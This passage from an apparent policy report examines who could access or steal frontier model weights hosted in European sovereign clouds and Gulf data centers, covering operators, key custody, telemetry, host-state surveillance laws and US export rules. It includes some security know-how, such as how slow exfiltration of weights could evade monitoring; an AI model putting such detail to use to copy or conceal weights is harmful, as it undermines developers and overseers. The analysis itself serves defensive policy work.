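OpenAI for Germany, the planned public-sector service on Delos Cloud, is the closest to doing so. SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced the service, which is meant to help with tasks such as managing records, in September 2025. It was due to launch in 2026, but with less than a month of the year left, neither company appears to have announced its opening. It may be late, or it may have started quietly with a few agencies.

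If it does open, it could involve many copies of the weights. SAP plans to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 GPUs for AI work. Kimi K3, the large downloadable model described earlier, runs on either eight recent chips or 32 older ones. If OpenAI's model were about that size and used all 4,000 GPUs, Delos Cloud would hold between 125 and 500 working copies. Whoever monitors the administrators would have to watch every machine, because a thief needs only one copy.

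Thales doesn't mention Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, in its description of S3NS. It describes managed AI services as something S3NS could add now that it has its qualification. S3NS therefore probably didn't offer Gemini when it qualified in December 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether it has added the model since. Frontier reports that Google and Thales have also announced an independently operated cloud in Germany, where the availability of Gemini could also be in question.

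Microsoft promises Bleu's customers the capabilities of Azure and Microsoft 365 but does not list the AI models. SAP plans to offer its own software on Bleu's platform, and E3 Magazine lists the French model developer Mistral AI among SAP's partners for the project. A French developer would have less to fear from a French operator than OpenAI would, if only because the developer and operator are subject to the same courts.

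Amazon's published answers on operations and security don't identify the AI models in its sovereign cloud either. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud is the most likely of the five to hold frontier weights already, because it covers Microsoft's ordinary European regions and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure.

The pattern from China may be repeating in Europe, with American developers' best models staying in regions that the vendor runs. The evidence is weaker than for China because it is mostly a lack of announcements rather than a published catalogue. Even if the pattern is real, it may not reflect distrust of the operators, since Delos Cloud's GPUs may not be ready.

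None of the companies' descriptions names anyone responsible for guarding a developer's weights. The OpenAI for Germany announcement promises high standards of sovereignty, privacy, compliance and resilience, all for the benefit of the German institutions. At least five companies would help run the service: OpenAI, Microsoft, SAP, Delos and Arvato. Their private contracts presumably make someone responsible for the weights.

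### How the five services compare

The table gives the answers to the five questions for each service. "Not described" means the companies' descriptions discussed above don't include an answer, though a private contract may well contain a good one.

| | S3NS | Bleu | Delos Cloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who employs the administrators?** | S3NS | Bleu, presumably | Arvato and probably Delos | An Amazon subsidiary in Germany | Microsoft |
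| **Who approves access?** | S3NS | Not described | Not described | Not described, but only AWS staff in the EU may operate the cloud | People living in Europe, with a European partner overseeing remote logins as the rollout proceeds |
| **Who holds the keys?** | Not described | Not described | Not described | AWS's key service, which AWS says its operators cannot read; customers can manage their own keys | Microsoft, or the customer for supported services |
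| **Who records activity?** | S3NS, presumably | Not described | Not described | AWS, presumably | Microsoft, in a tamper-evident ledger |
| **Who reads the records?** | Security teams at S3NS and Thales, presumably | Not described | Not described | AWS's European security team, presumably | The European overseers, presumably; eligible customers can register for logs |

Microsoft and Amazon have explained more about their own staff than Bleu and Delos Cloud have about theirs, possibly because European buyers distrust American providers and ask them harder questions. A French ministry, for example, has little reason to ask Bleu how it would stop a French administrator from stealing from an American company.

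Microsoft's engineers are getting an outside overseer when they log in to Microsoft's European regions, but no published document describes equivalent oversight for Arvato's engineers, who run the same technology on Delos Cloud. Yet OpenAI plans to offer its models to the German government on Delos Cloud.

### Protection from the vendor and protection from the operator

Like the earlier Chinese and German services, these clouds mainly protect customers from the vendor and from foreign governments that might give the vendor orders. Hiring EU residents as administrators makes it harder for the US government to pressure them, but easier for the French or German government. The residency rule doesn't help an American developer who is worried about a dishonest local employee or an order from the host state, and it could make things slightly worse.

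Technical barriers protect developers and cloud customers more equally. If Nitro does stop operators from reading a server's memory, it protects a developer's weights as well as a hospital's records, whatever country the operator comes from. An outside team that watches administrators' sessions could also protect both, provided it looks for weight theft too and must report what it finds to the developer.

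S3NS's quarantine is harder for the developer to benefit from. If Google offered Gemini on S3NS's cloud, a copy of the weights might end up in the quarantine environment as well as in production, because S3NS intercepts and opens the software that Google sends. Google could keep the weights encrypted and release the key only after attestation, which would let S3NS examine the program without seeing the weights.

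If Google held the key, S3NS would need it from Google every time it started the model, and S3NS exists to remove this sort of dependency. If S3NS held the key instead, Google would lose its best protection against S3NS.

OpenAI and Delos Cloud face the same choice. As a possible compromise, the developer could release keys for a fixed period, perhaps a few months, to protected servers that could restart the model on their own during that time. An order from Washington then couldn't cut off a ministry overnight, and the developer wouldn't have handed over the weights permanently. This would require hardware that protects the key, the weights and the expiry date from the people who run the machines.

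## Site visits and public statements on Gulf AI data centers

OpenAI is supposed to help run the machines that will hold its model weights at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. But the Emirati company G42 is constructing the buildings and probably owns the chips, so people outside OpenAI may still have considerable physical access to the machines.

The public evidence on Gulf sites consists mostly of launch announcements, satellite images, press reports and a trip by American researchers. Most of it concerns chips, with only occasional mention of model weights, because Washington has mainly worried that China would get to use the chips.

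### Who does what at Stargate UAE

In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster that will be the first part of a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus. G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE president's website. NVIDIA supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the network. G42 is also paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site.

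Ownership of the chips is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but it cites reports that G42, Oracle or both could buy 100,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year. In October 2025 the US government approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 received its own approval a month later. G42 and Oracle may therefore each own some of the chips.

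Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A government that wanted a copy of a model's weights would normally have to order a company to hand them over, and the company might refuse, stall or warn the developer. In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon could both give that order and receive it. He may never want to give one, but a developer can't count on G42 to resist the host state.

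### Two finished buildings

On December 8, 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the systems before regular use. Nagraj (2026) adds in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman.

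Epoch AI had projected that both Abu Dhabi buildings would be operating by December 1, with computing power equal to about 253,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The forecast was good, even though Epoch AI's newest satellite image was from November 2025. Commissioning has only just begun, so OpenAI's models are probably not running there yet. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028.

The rest of the campus may be quite different from the original plan. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites four unnamed people who expect a network of data centers across the country instead of one large campus. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. If the network goes ahead, each site will need its own guards and technicians, so more people will work near the machines.

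The war with Iran prompted the rethink. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The damage shows that Gulf sites are vulnerable to physical attack, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen data or weights from them.

### What "operated by" leaves open

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the planned capacity and the opening year, but doesn't explain what OpenAI or Oracle will do on site and never mentions model weights. "Operate" could mean that Oracle's administrators run the whole control plane and Oracle's technicians do every repair, or that OpenAI and Oracle control the software remotely while Khazna's staff do all the physical work.

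Khazna is most likely to keep responsibility for power, cooling and guards, because data center landlords commonly provide them. Staff who control the power can't use it to read a model's weights, but they could crash a server. Crashes lead to the kind of debugging session that can bypass an accelerator's protection.

Repairs are a bigger worry. If each copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 runs on 32 H100 chips, the number Hyperstack used, the first two buildings could hold about 7,900 working copies. With so many machines, parts will presumably fail every day, and somebody will have to open the servers. If G42 owns the chips, it might want its own technicians to do this. Oracle might insist on doing it instead, or NVIDIA's engineers might come in for warranty work.

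Ownership could also matter when the contract ends or in a dispute. A tenant can wipe the drives before returning the machines only if the owner still gives it access. The partners' contracts may well settle all this, and OpenAI presumably asked about it, but the public statements do not identify the repair staff.

### The CSIS visit of October 2024

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published the most detailed outside account of G42's security, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, Lennart Heim of RAND and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote the paper, which is based on an October 2024 trip by a delegation of American technology and security scholars.

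The UAE government paid for the travel and accommodation of some members of the delegation. RAND paid for its own people, and CSIS paid for the research and writing from its general funds. The Emirati embassy in Washington helped arrange meetings and suggested people to meet, though the delegation could decline. The UAE had no input into the text. The paper freely criticises G42 and the UAE and recommends proceeding with caution, so the hospitality doesn't seem to have made it flattering, but it could still have influenced which people and places the delegation saw.

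The four toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Microsoft and G42 executives put the capacity of a planned 30-megawatt building at about 15,000 H100 chips, so this one might hold around 10,000. G42 also gave the team documents that describe several groups of controls:

- ordinary data center policies on staff, networks and the security of the campus
- US export licence requirements, including record-keeping and reports of violations
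- more than 100 controls that G42 said it had voluntarily adopted from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST
- checks on customers, with special attention to those who train frontier models

The visitors found no evidence against G42's claims. They thought the controls were plausible and consistent with normal industry practice, but wrote that they could not fully verify them. The documents also lacked the technical detail needed to judge whether the controls were a real improvement. NIST's catalogue contains far more than 100 controls, so it matters which ones G42 left out. How G42 applies the others matters just as much. For example, a rule limiting administrators to the access they need could leave three people or 300 with access to a server's memory.

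Unlike most sources on sovereign clouds, CSIS discusses model weights, and it warns that hosting them abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly if a data center's security is poor. It also points out that commercial security standards mainly address privacy and ordinary cybercrime, not a determined attack by a state such as China, a criticism that applies to American data centers too.

The paper describes no test of the controls. The team could, for example, have picked a server, asked for a list of everyone who had logged in to it the previous week, and compared that list with the staff rota. Even this would have been limited evidence about Stargate UAE, which has different operators and didn't exist at the time.

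A G42 executive complained to the visitors that compliance made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors. This suggests that at least some of the controls were real, but it also means that G42 would have a reason to drop them if the US government stopped requiring them.

### What G42 has claimed since

G42 made further claims about its data centers in October 2025, while it was trying to persuade Washington to let it own the most advanced chips, so it had an interest in sounding secure. Some of the measures it described would still help protect model weights.

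Semafor reports that the computing equipment is physically separate from all other systems, including security cameras and cooling. Cameras and cooling controllers are often less secure than servers, and the separation should stop an attacker who breaks into them from reaching the servers. This is a good precaution in a building where several companies' staff work, but it doesn't stop a technician who has badge access to both sets of equipment.

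G42 also screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the data centers. Semafor doesn't report what the screening involves or whether anyone outside G42 reviews the results. The ban is a crude measure because China could recruit someone of another nationality, and it doesn't protect against theft on behalf of the UAE.

The computing equipment uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. The standard concerns the quality of the encryption, so a developer would still need to know who holds the keys.

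In February 2026, G42 described its wider set of rules as a Regulated Technology Environment, developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It includes access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and measures to keep uses separate. The US State Department called this environment "already operational" after a meeting in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is stronger evidence than G42's word alone, but the State Department was promoting the partnership, and its statement included no test results.

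### Who receives the telemetry

The data centers collect extensive telemetry, or automatic measurements of equipment activity. According to Semafor, it lets G42 spot unusual activity as it happens, such as a change in computing use that suggests a customer is training a dangerously large model. Because G42 receives the data, this monitoring would help against a rogue customer but much less against G42's own administrators or an order from its chairman.

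G42's February 2026 announcement could widen the audience. The company said it intended to build a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are authorised to do. It also plans to use cryptography to track computing use down to individual tokens. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that American policymakers could get "total transparency" about whether anyone was improperly accessing clusters G42 owns and uses. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes him as calling the scheme voluntary.

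It is unclear how much of the common operating picture exists. When G42 won approval to buy chips, it said in a press release that the licence built on one the two countries had already developed (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). But a few months later G42 announced that it intended to develop one, and the State Department then said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. G42 may have used the phrase loosely in the press release, to mean a shared understanding.

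In its announcement, G42 promises regulators "structured engagement channels", which could mean anything from a live feed to a quarterly meeting. It makes no promises to model developers. Since Helberg spoke of clusters "used and owned" by G42, the scheme might not apply to Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate.

If American officials did receive the data, they would be well placed to notice missing chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, by the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes location verification as a way for regulators to learn where chips are. But someone can copy weights without moving any chips. Token tracking might reveal a stolen model running on G42's own cluster, but it wouldn't reveal the theft, because copying a file generates no tokens and takes very little computing power.

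To detect someone copying model weights, staff would have to monitor traffic leaving the building, requests for decryption keys and administrators' sessions. G42's telemetry may include these, but a thief who sent the data out slowly could still be hard to spot. Kimi K3's file would take about 35 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, which is probably a small flow for a building of this size. A monitoring team might notice it only if they knew which servers should be sending data and where to.

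G42 also has less reason to share its records than it did in February. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced chips for the UAE in July 2026, along with the security conditions on earlier shipments. It warns that weights may become harder to protect because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. But Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would restore some of that oversight.

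### Microsoft's Azure and Core42's controls

Microsoft already runs AI services in the UAE, and the division of work is clearer there than at Stargate. CSIS describes Khazna as the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers there, including the one in Ajman. Microsoft operates the cloud, so it presumably employs the administrators. Khazna's known owners are G42 and the Emirati state-owned telecom company e&, which held 60% and 40% as of 2021. CSIS notes that e& also works with the Chinese company Huawei. An AI developer that trusts Microsoft's staff would therefore still need to ask who is allowed to enter the server rooms.

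Microsoft and G42 have signed what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, though it is a binding contract between the two companies. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and checks on customers. Microsoft consulted both governments when drafting it and says it built a compliance system based on auditing standards. In its summary of the agreement, Microsoft doesn't mention weights or say who would decide whether G42 had broken the terms. Microsoft isn't a neutral judge of G42, in which it has invested $1.5 billion. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board.

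Core42, G42's cloud company, adds its own controls to Azure for government bodies and regulated businesses. Its software encrypts all of a customer's data and uses Azure's confidential computing. G42 told the CSIS visitors that if a foreign court ordered Microsoft to hand over the data, Microsoft could comply, but the files would be unreadable. One intended use is a national genome project that had collected about 700,000 DNA samples.

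This protects Emirati data against Microsoft and the US government. Whether it would protect a model's weights depends on who runs the model. If Microsoft offers the model as an ordinary Azure service, Core42's layer probably never handles the weights. If Core42 runs the model inside its own encrypted environment, Core42 might hold the keys, and the encryption would then keep Microsoft and perhaps the developer from accessing the weights. CSIS doesn't say who holds the keys.

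Talal Al Kaissi, G42's spokesman for the February framework, was also the interim head of Core42. He was presenting the monitoring system while running one of the businesses it would presumably monitor.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, is further behind. In November 2025 the US government approved the export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips to Humain and G42. Just Security estimates that these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years. It received at least some of the approved chips in December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using them by mid-2026.

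NVIDIA's role is to supply hardware, which doesn't require any developer to send weights. The arrangement would become riskier if an American developer rented Humain's machines to run a closed model. Just Security's account doesn't mention a deal of this kind or cover Humain's controls on staff. It describes both Humain and G42 as hoping to train their own frontier models. A company with that ambition could run stolen weights, study them or use them as a starting point, so they would be worth much more to it than to a company that only rents out machines.

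### Which frontier models run in the Gulf

The clearest evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In August 2026, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that it was the only model available with UAE inference residency in ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Inference residency requires GPT-5.2's weights to be in the country. They can't have been at Stargate UAE because its buildings weren't finished. OpenAI may have used Microsoft's data centers, but tbreak doesn't identify the site.

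The option excluded the newer GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its more valuable weights out of the Gulf, which would be a sensible precaution. It may also have had too few chips there or not finished the work.

Microsoft probably holds more models in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it was using its chips there "to provide access to advanced AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic", open-source developers and Microsoft. Taken literally, this means OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights were already in the country. But Microsoft didn't name the models, and "provide access" could also describe servers that forward requests to another country.

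Azure's catalogue doesn't establish whether a model runs in the Gulf either. Microsoft says that under its "global" option, any Azure region where a model is deployed may process a customer's request. A bank in Dubai could therefore buy access to a model through Azure and have its requests processed in Sweden.

At least one of OpenAI's closed models runs in the UAE, and others probably do too, whereas there is no public confirmation of a closed frontier model in the partner-operated regions in China and Europe. American companies seem to have kept the daily administration for themselves, which may be why they were willing to send weights even though G42 is the builder and landlord.

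Official statements reveal little about how anyone guards these copies of model weights. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in 2025 that the partnership was setting a "Gold Standard" for securing models as well as chips and data (Fortune, 2025). The article quotes no details of the standard.

### What a tour, a satellite image or a company statement can prove

A guided tour is good evidence of things that are hard to fake for a short visit, such as how many locked doors stand between the street and the servers, and which companies made the equipment. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched G42 remove Huawei hardware. This is decent evidence that G42 removed a lot of it, but not that none remains in a building the staff didn't enter. Visitors also can't see who has administrator rights. They would learn more if they chose the building themselves, arrived at short notice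 and brought someone who could read the access logs.

Analysts can get satellite images without the host's cooperation. Epoch AI could use them to date the start of land clearing to June 2025 and see two partly built halls that November. Analysts can also use such images to estimate how much power a site will use and roughly when it will open. The images don't show who owns the chips, so Epoch AI must have relied on other evidence to call G42 the "likely" owner.

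Company statements are most useful when they include something outsiders can later check. The Stargate partners said in May 2025 that 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, and by December of that year Khazna had finished the buildings, so the schedule was at least close. Claims about staff and access are much harder to check, and can mislead even if they are true. G42 told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

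Even if G42's statement that it bans Chinese nationals is accurate, a developer would still know little about who can log in from outside the building. A developer negotiating with G42 should ask for statements that are easier to disprove, such as the name of every company whose staff may open a server and the number of people who can change its access rules.

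## Laws and export licences that bind the operator

A government may order an operating partner to break its contractual promises to a developer. The host state has authority over everyone who works in the region, and the vendor's home state has authority over the company that wrote the software. When the home state is the United States, it also decides which chips the region may receive and on what conditions.

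Nearly all of these laws deal with messages, business records or chips. The one published American rule that named closed model weights went unenforced, and the Commerce Department deleted it in November 2026.

### What the host state can order

China has the broadest law of this kind. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. The law would easily cover a demand for an AI model's weights, because neither article limits the duty to certain kinds of data and Article 2 lists economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work serves.

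An agency could therefore ask a 21Vianet administrator to copy a disk, and 21Vianet would probably break the law if it told Microsoft or the developer. Article 29 allows up to 15 days' detention for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work, and prosecution if the leak is a crime. The words "in accordance with the law" formally limit the agency's power. To enforce that limit, 21Vianet would have to object to the agency itself or go to a Chinese court, and it seems very unlikely to do so for an American AI company.

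China's Data Security Law (2021) could also hinder the investigation of a theft of weights. Article 36 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so American investigators might never see 21Vianet's logs.

French law is narrower and provides for more review. Article L. 853-2 of the Internal Security Code lets the intelligence services copy data stored in a computer system. The prime minister must authorise the copying after an independent commission gives its opinion. Article L. 811-3 lists the permitted purposes, which include France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. Read literally, these articles cover an American company's weights on S3NS or Bleu.

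The operator's own duty to help mostly concerns encryption. Under Article L. 871-1, a company that provides encryption services has 72 hours to give authorised officials the means to decrypt data it encrypted. Officials can also tell the company to do the decryption itself, unless it shows that it can't. Anyone who helps carry out such surveillance and reveals it commits an offence under Article L. 881-1, so S3NS couldn't legally warn the developer.

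The French government can also influence S3NS as the largest shareholder in Thales, which controls S3NS. A Google Cloud executive described this ownership to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). France would still have a lot to lose by using S3NS to take a foreign developer's weights, because getting caught would scare off other developers. A French order also seems much more likely than a Chinese one to face real scrutiny before anyone carries it out.

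Emirati law is harder to assess because the clearest published rules cover criminal investigations and personal data, not intelligence work. Prosecutors can order searches and seizures. The 2021 data protection law covers only personal data and exempts data held by security and judicial authorities, so it gives a model developer no protection. The penal code punishes the disclosure of defence secrets, and a security agency could probably describe its own request as one. G42's chairman is the national security adviser, so the government may not need a statute to get G42's cooperation.

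One proposed remedy, a "data embassy", would place data stored in a Gulf data center under American jurisdiction. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* discussed the idea in 2025, when it was unknown whether US officials had adopted it or whether local partners would agree. A data embassy would give the developer a good legal argument against an Emirati order, but the guards and technicians would still live in the UAE.

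An operator can hand over only what it can access, so keeping the key outside the region limits all these powers. A determined state could still order the operator's staff to tamper with a running server, though that is harder and more likely to leave traces.

Secrecy duties also weaken the common contractual promise to tell the developer about any government demand, because an operator can't keep it when the law forbids disclosure. Logs sent automatically to a server the developer controls would be more useful, since the operator would have to interrupt or falsify them to hide an order, and the developer could treat a gap as a warning.

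### What Washington can reach through the vendor

The CLOUD Act of 2018 ended a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to American prosecutors. It requires companies that provide communications or remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored outside the United States. A court can also forbid the company to tell anyone, including the customer, about an order to produce data.

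At a French Senate inquiry on June 10, 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* (2025) reports that he conceded he couldn't. ActuIA's *Sensitive Data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The admission is strong evidence because it hurt Microsoft's case when the company was trying to reassure the senators.

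Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave the company's fuller defence to the Assemblée nationale a year later, also under oath. She said that the Act doesn't allow bulk access, and that American authorities can get the content of a customer's files only if a judge finds probable cause that the files contain evidence of a specific serious crime. She added that Microsoft contests requests for customers' data as a matter of course and had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. That last claim doesn't cover private companies, such as AI developers.

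Witnesses at both hearings were discussing customer data in general, not access to model weights, but the Act could plausibly cover weights too. De Bilbao mentioned that Azure's catalogue of more than 11,000 models includes some from the French developer Mistral. If Mistral rented storage on Azure and uploaded a closed model, the weights would be customer content under Microsoft's control. If Microsoft sold the model as its own service, an American court could probably still compel Microsoft to hand over the weights with an ordinary warrant or subpoena.

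Even so, the Act would be a poor tool for acquiring someone else's technology, because weights are rarely evidence of a crime, except perhaps when prosecutors are looking for a stolen copy. American developers have even less reason to worry about the Act, since their government can give them orders directly.

A partner-operated region makes a CLOUD Act order harder to carry out. De Bilbao said that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu or operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. If these descriptions are right, Microsoft and Google could truthfully say that they don't control the data. Support sessions and software updates could weaken that claim, because a court might ask whether a vendor that can get access has control.

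European governments have a similar power over criminal evidence. De Bilbao pointed to a 2023 EU regulation that lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce evidence, wherever the data is stored. It has applied since August 2026. For a developer with weights on Delos Cloud, this means that authorities in other member states, as well as in Germany, could demand data.

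### American conditions on data centers abroad

The most detailed American demands on foreign operators date from October 2024. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) created a "validated end-user" programme for data centers. An approved operator could receive advanced chips without a new licence for every shipment, though the programme excluded China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In return, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wanted applicants to supply:

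- a personnel security plan and the policies on employees' access to buildings and systems
- a logging and monitoring plan
- a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents
- a list of current and potential customers
- agreement to on-site reviews by US officials

The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would assess the application, and the host government had to give assurances about safe use of the technology. Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year. BIS could add conditions, such as barring people who worked for countries of concern.

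The programme protected chips, and officials wanted to know whether they had left the building or were serving a forbidden customer. A logging plan could meet that need but might not record an administrator copying a file. The application form also specified the plans' contents only loosely. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a June 2026 copy of the regulations, lists the same plans but sets no minimum period for keeping logs and does not require anyone outside the company to read them. It mentions third-party monitoring only as an example of a security measure.

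The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule gave model weights their own export control in January 2025. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it exempted models that anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. However, the most advanced American models could be stored abroad only under "stringent security conditions".

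The exemption for weaker closed models would have widened over time, because every strong downloadable release, such as Kimi K3 in July 2026, would have raised the threshold below which closed models were exempt.

The diffusion rule's main duties were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS announced this in a press release and left the text of the rule in place. In May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the press release was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, so for 18 months the United States had a control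 on model weights that it did not enforce.

### Licences for the Gulf

Existing rules still required licences for chips going to the Gulf, so the administration could set terms deal by deal. It attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to its November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, according to Just Security. These licences also limited Chinese companies' remote use of the data centers. The full terms don't seem to be public, so it is unclear what they required of the operators' staff, what had to be logged, or whether anyone had a right to inspect. BIS presumably received the reports. The approvals covered chips, and only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

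That month the Commerce Department replaced this arrangement for the UAE with a list of approved companies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. All ten can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule appears to set no conditions on staff, access logs or site inspections for these deliveries, and it doesn't mention model weights.

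G42 and Core42 have approval only until April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. BIS would be considering their compliance record at that point and could also ask about their administrators. It might not ask about weights, since the approval is for chips.

### The directive on Anthropic's models

The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models went much further than any of these rules, but it imposed no known duties on an operator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it as a private letter, which News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes. The order covered exports of the Mythos and Fable models to any destination and access by foreigners. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*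 (2026), a Reuters story, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. On June 26, a second letter exempted them, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick then withdrew all the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models could be diverted.

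While it lasted, the order would have made it unlawful for a foreign administrator to receive the weights, but it was a very blunt way to protect them because it treated a French engineer with access to the servers much like a French customer typing questions. It required no site inspections, and Anthropic enforced it by switching the models off. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

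### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule puts duties directly on data center operators, but those duties concern their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center in any country if it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. An operator that starts supplying such computing later also needs a licence. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers.

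Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That is about 760 H100 chips, a small part of any large data center. An operator could comply fully by checking its customers' shareholders, without monitoring its own administrators.

The same rule, in force since November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this removes entry 4E091, which covered model weights, from the export control list.

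### A worked case: weights on a foreign-run server

Suppose an American developer encrypts a closed model's weights in Virginia and sends them to a partner-operated region in France. The region's administrators are mostly French, with a few from other countries. Whether this counts as an export depends on the stage of the process.

**Sending the file.** American regulations treat sending an item out of the country as an export. They exempt technology and software under end-to-end encryption if the encryption meets a recognised standard, no third party gets the key, and the sender doesn't deliberately store the file in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Storing an encrypted file in France while the key stays in Virginia is therefore probably not an export. Storing it in 21Vianet's region would be, because that region is in China, which is under an American arms embargo.

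**Loading the model.** Once the developer releases the key to a server in France, the weights become readable there and the exception probably no longer applies, so the developer has exported them. Now that entry 4E091 is gone, the weights most likely fall under EAR99, the category for unlisted items, which can go to most countries without a licence.

The regulations may not cover weights at all. Mayer Brown points out that "technology" in the export statute means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the June letter did not identify which items Anthropic's models were necessary for. This hardly changes the result for France, since the developer needs no licence either way.

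The regulations also treat releasing technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the file doesn't move. Lawyers call this a deemed export when it happens in the United States and a deemed reexport when it happens elsewhere. BIS has interpreted "release" to require actual access, so hiring a foreign administrator is not by itself an export, even if that person could open the weights.

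**Copying the weights.** If an administrator copies the file, that is a release. But because the weights are an unlisted item, a release to a citizen of most countries would not need a licence. Even sending the copy on to China might not break export rules, unless, for example, the recipient was a restricted company or a military intelligence agency. This is a strange result, because shipping the server's advanced chips to China without a licence would clearly violate export controls. The administrator would still have committed other crimes, such as stealing trade secrets.

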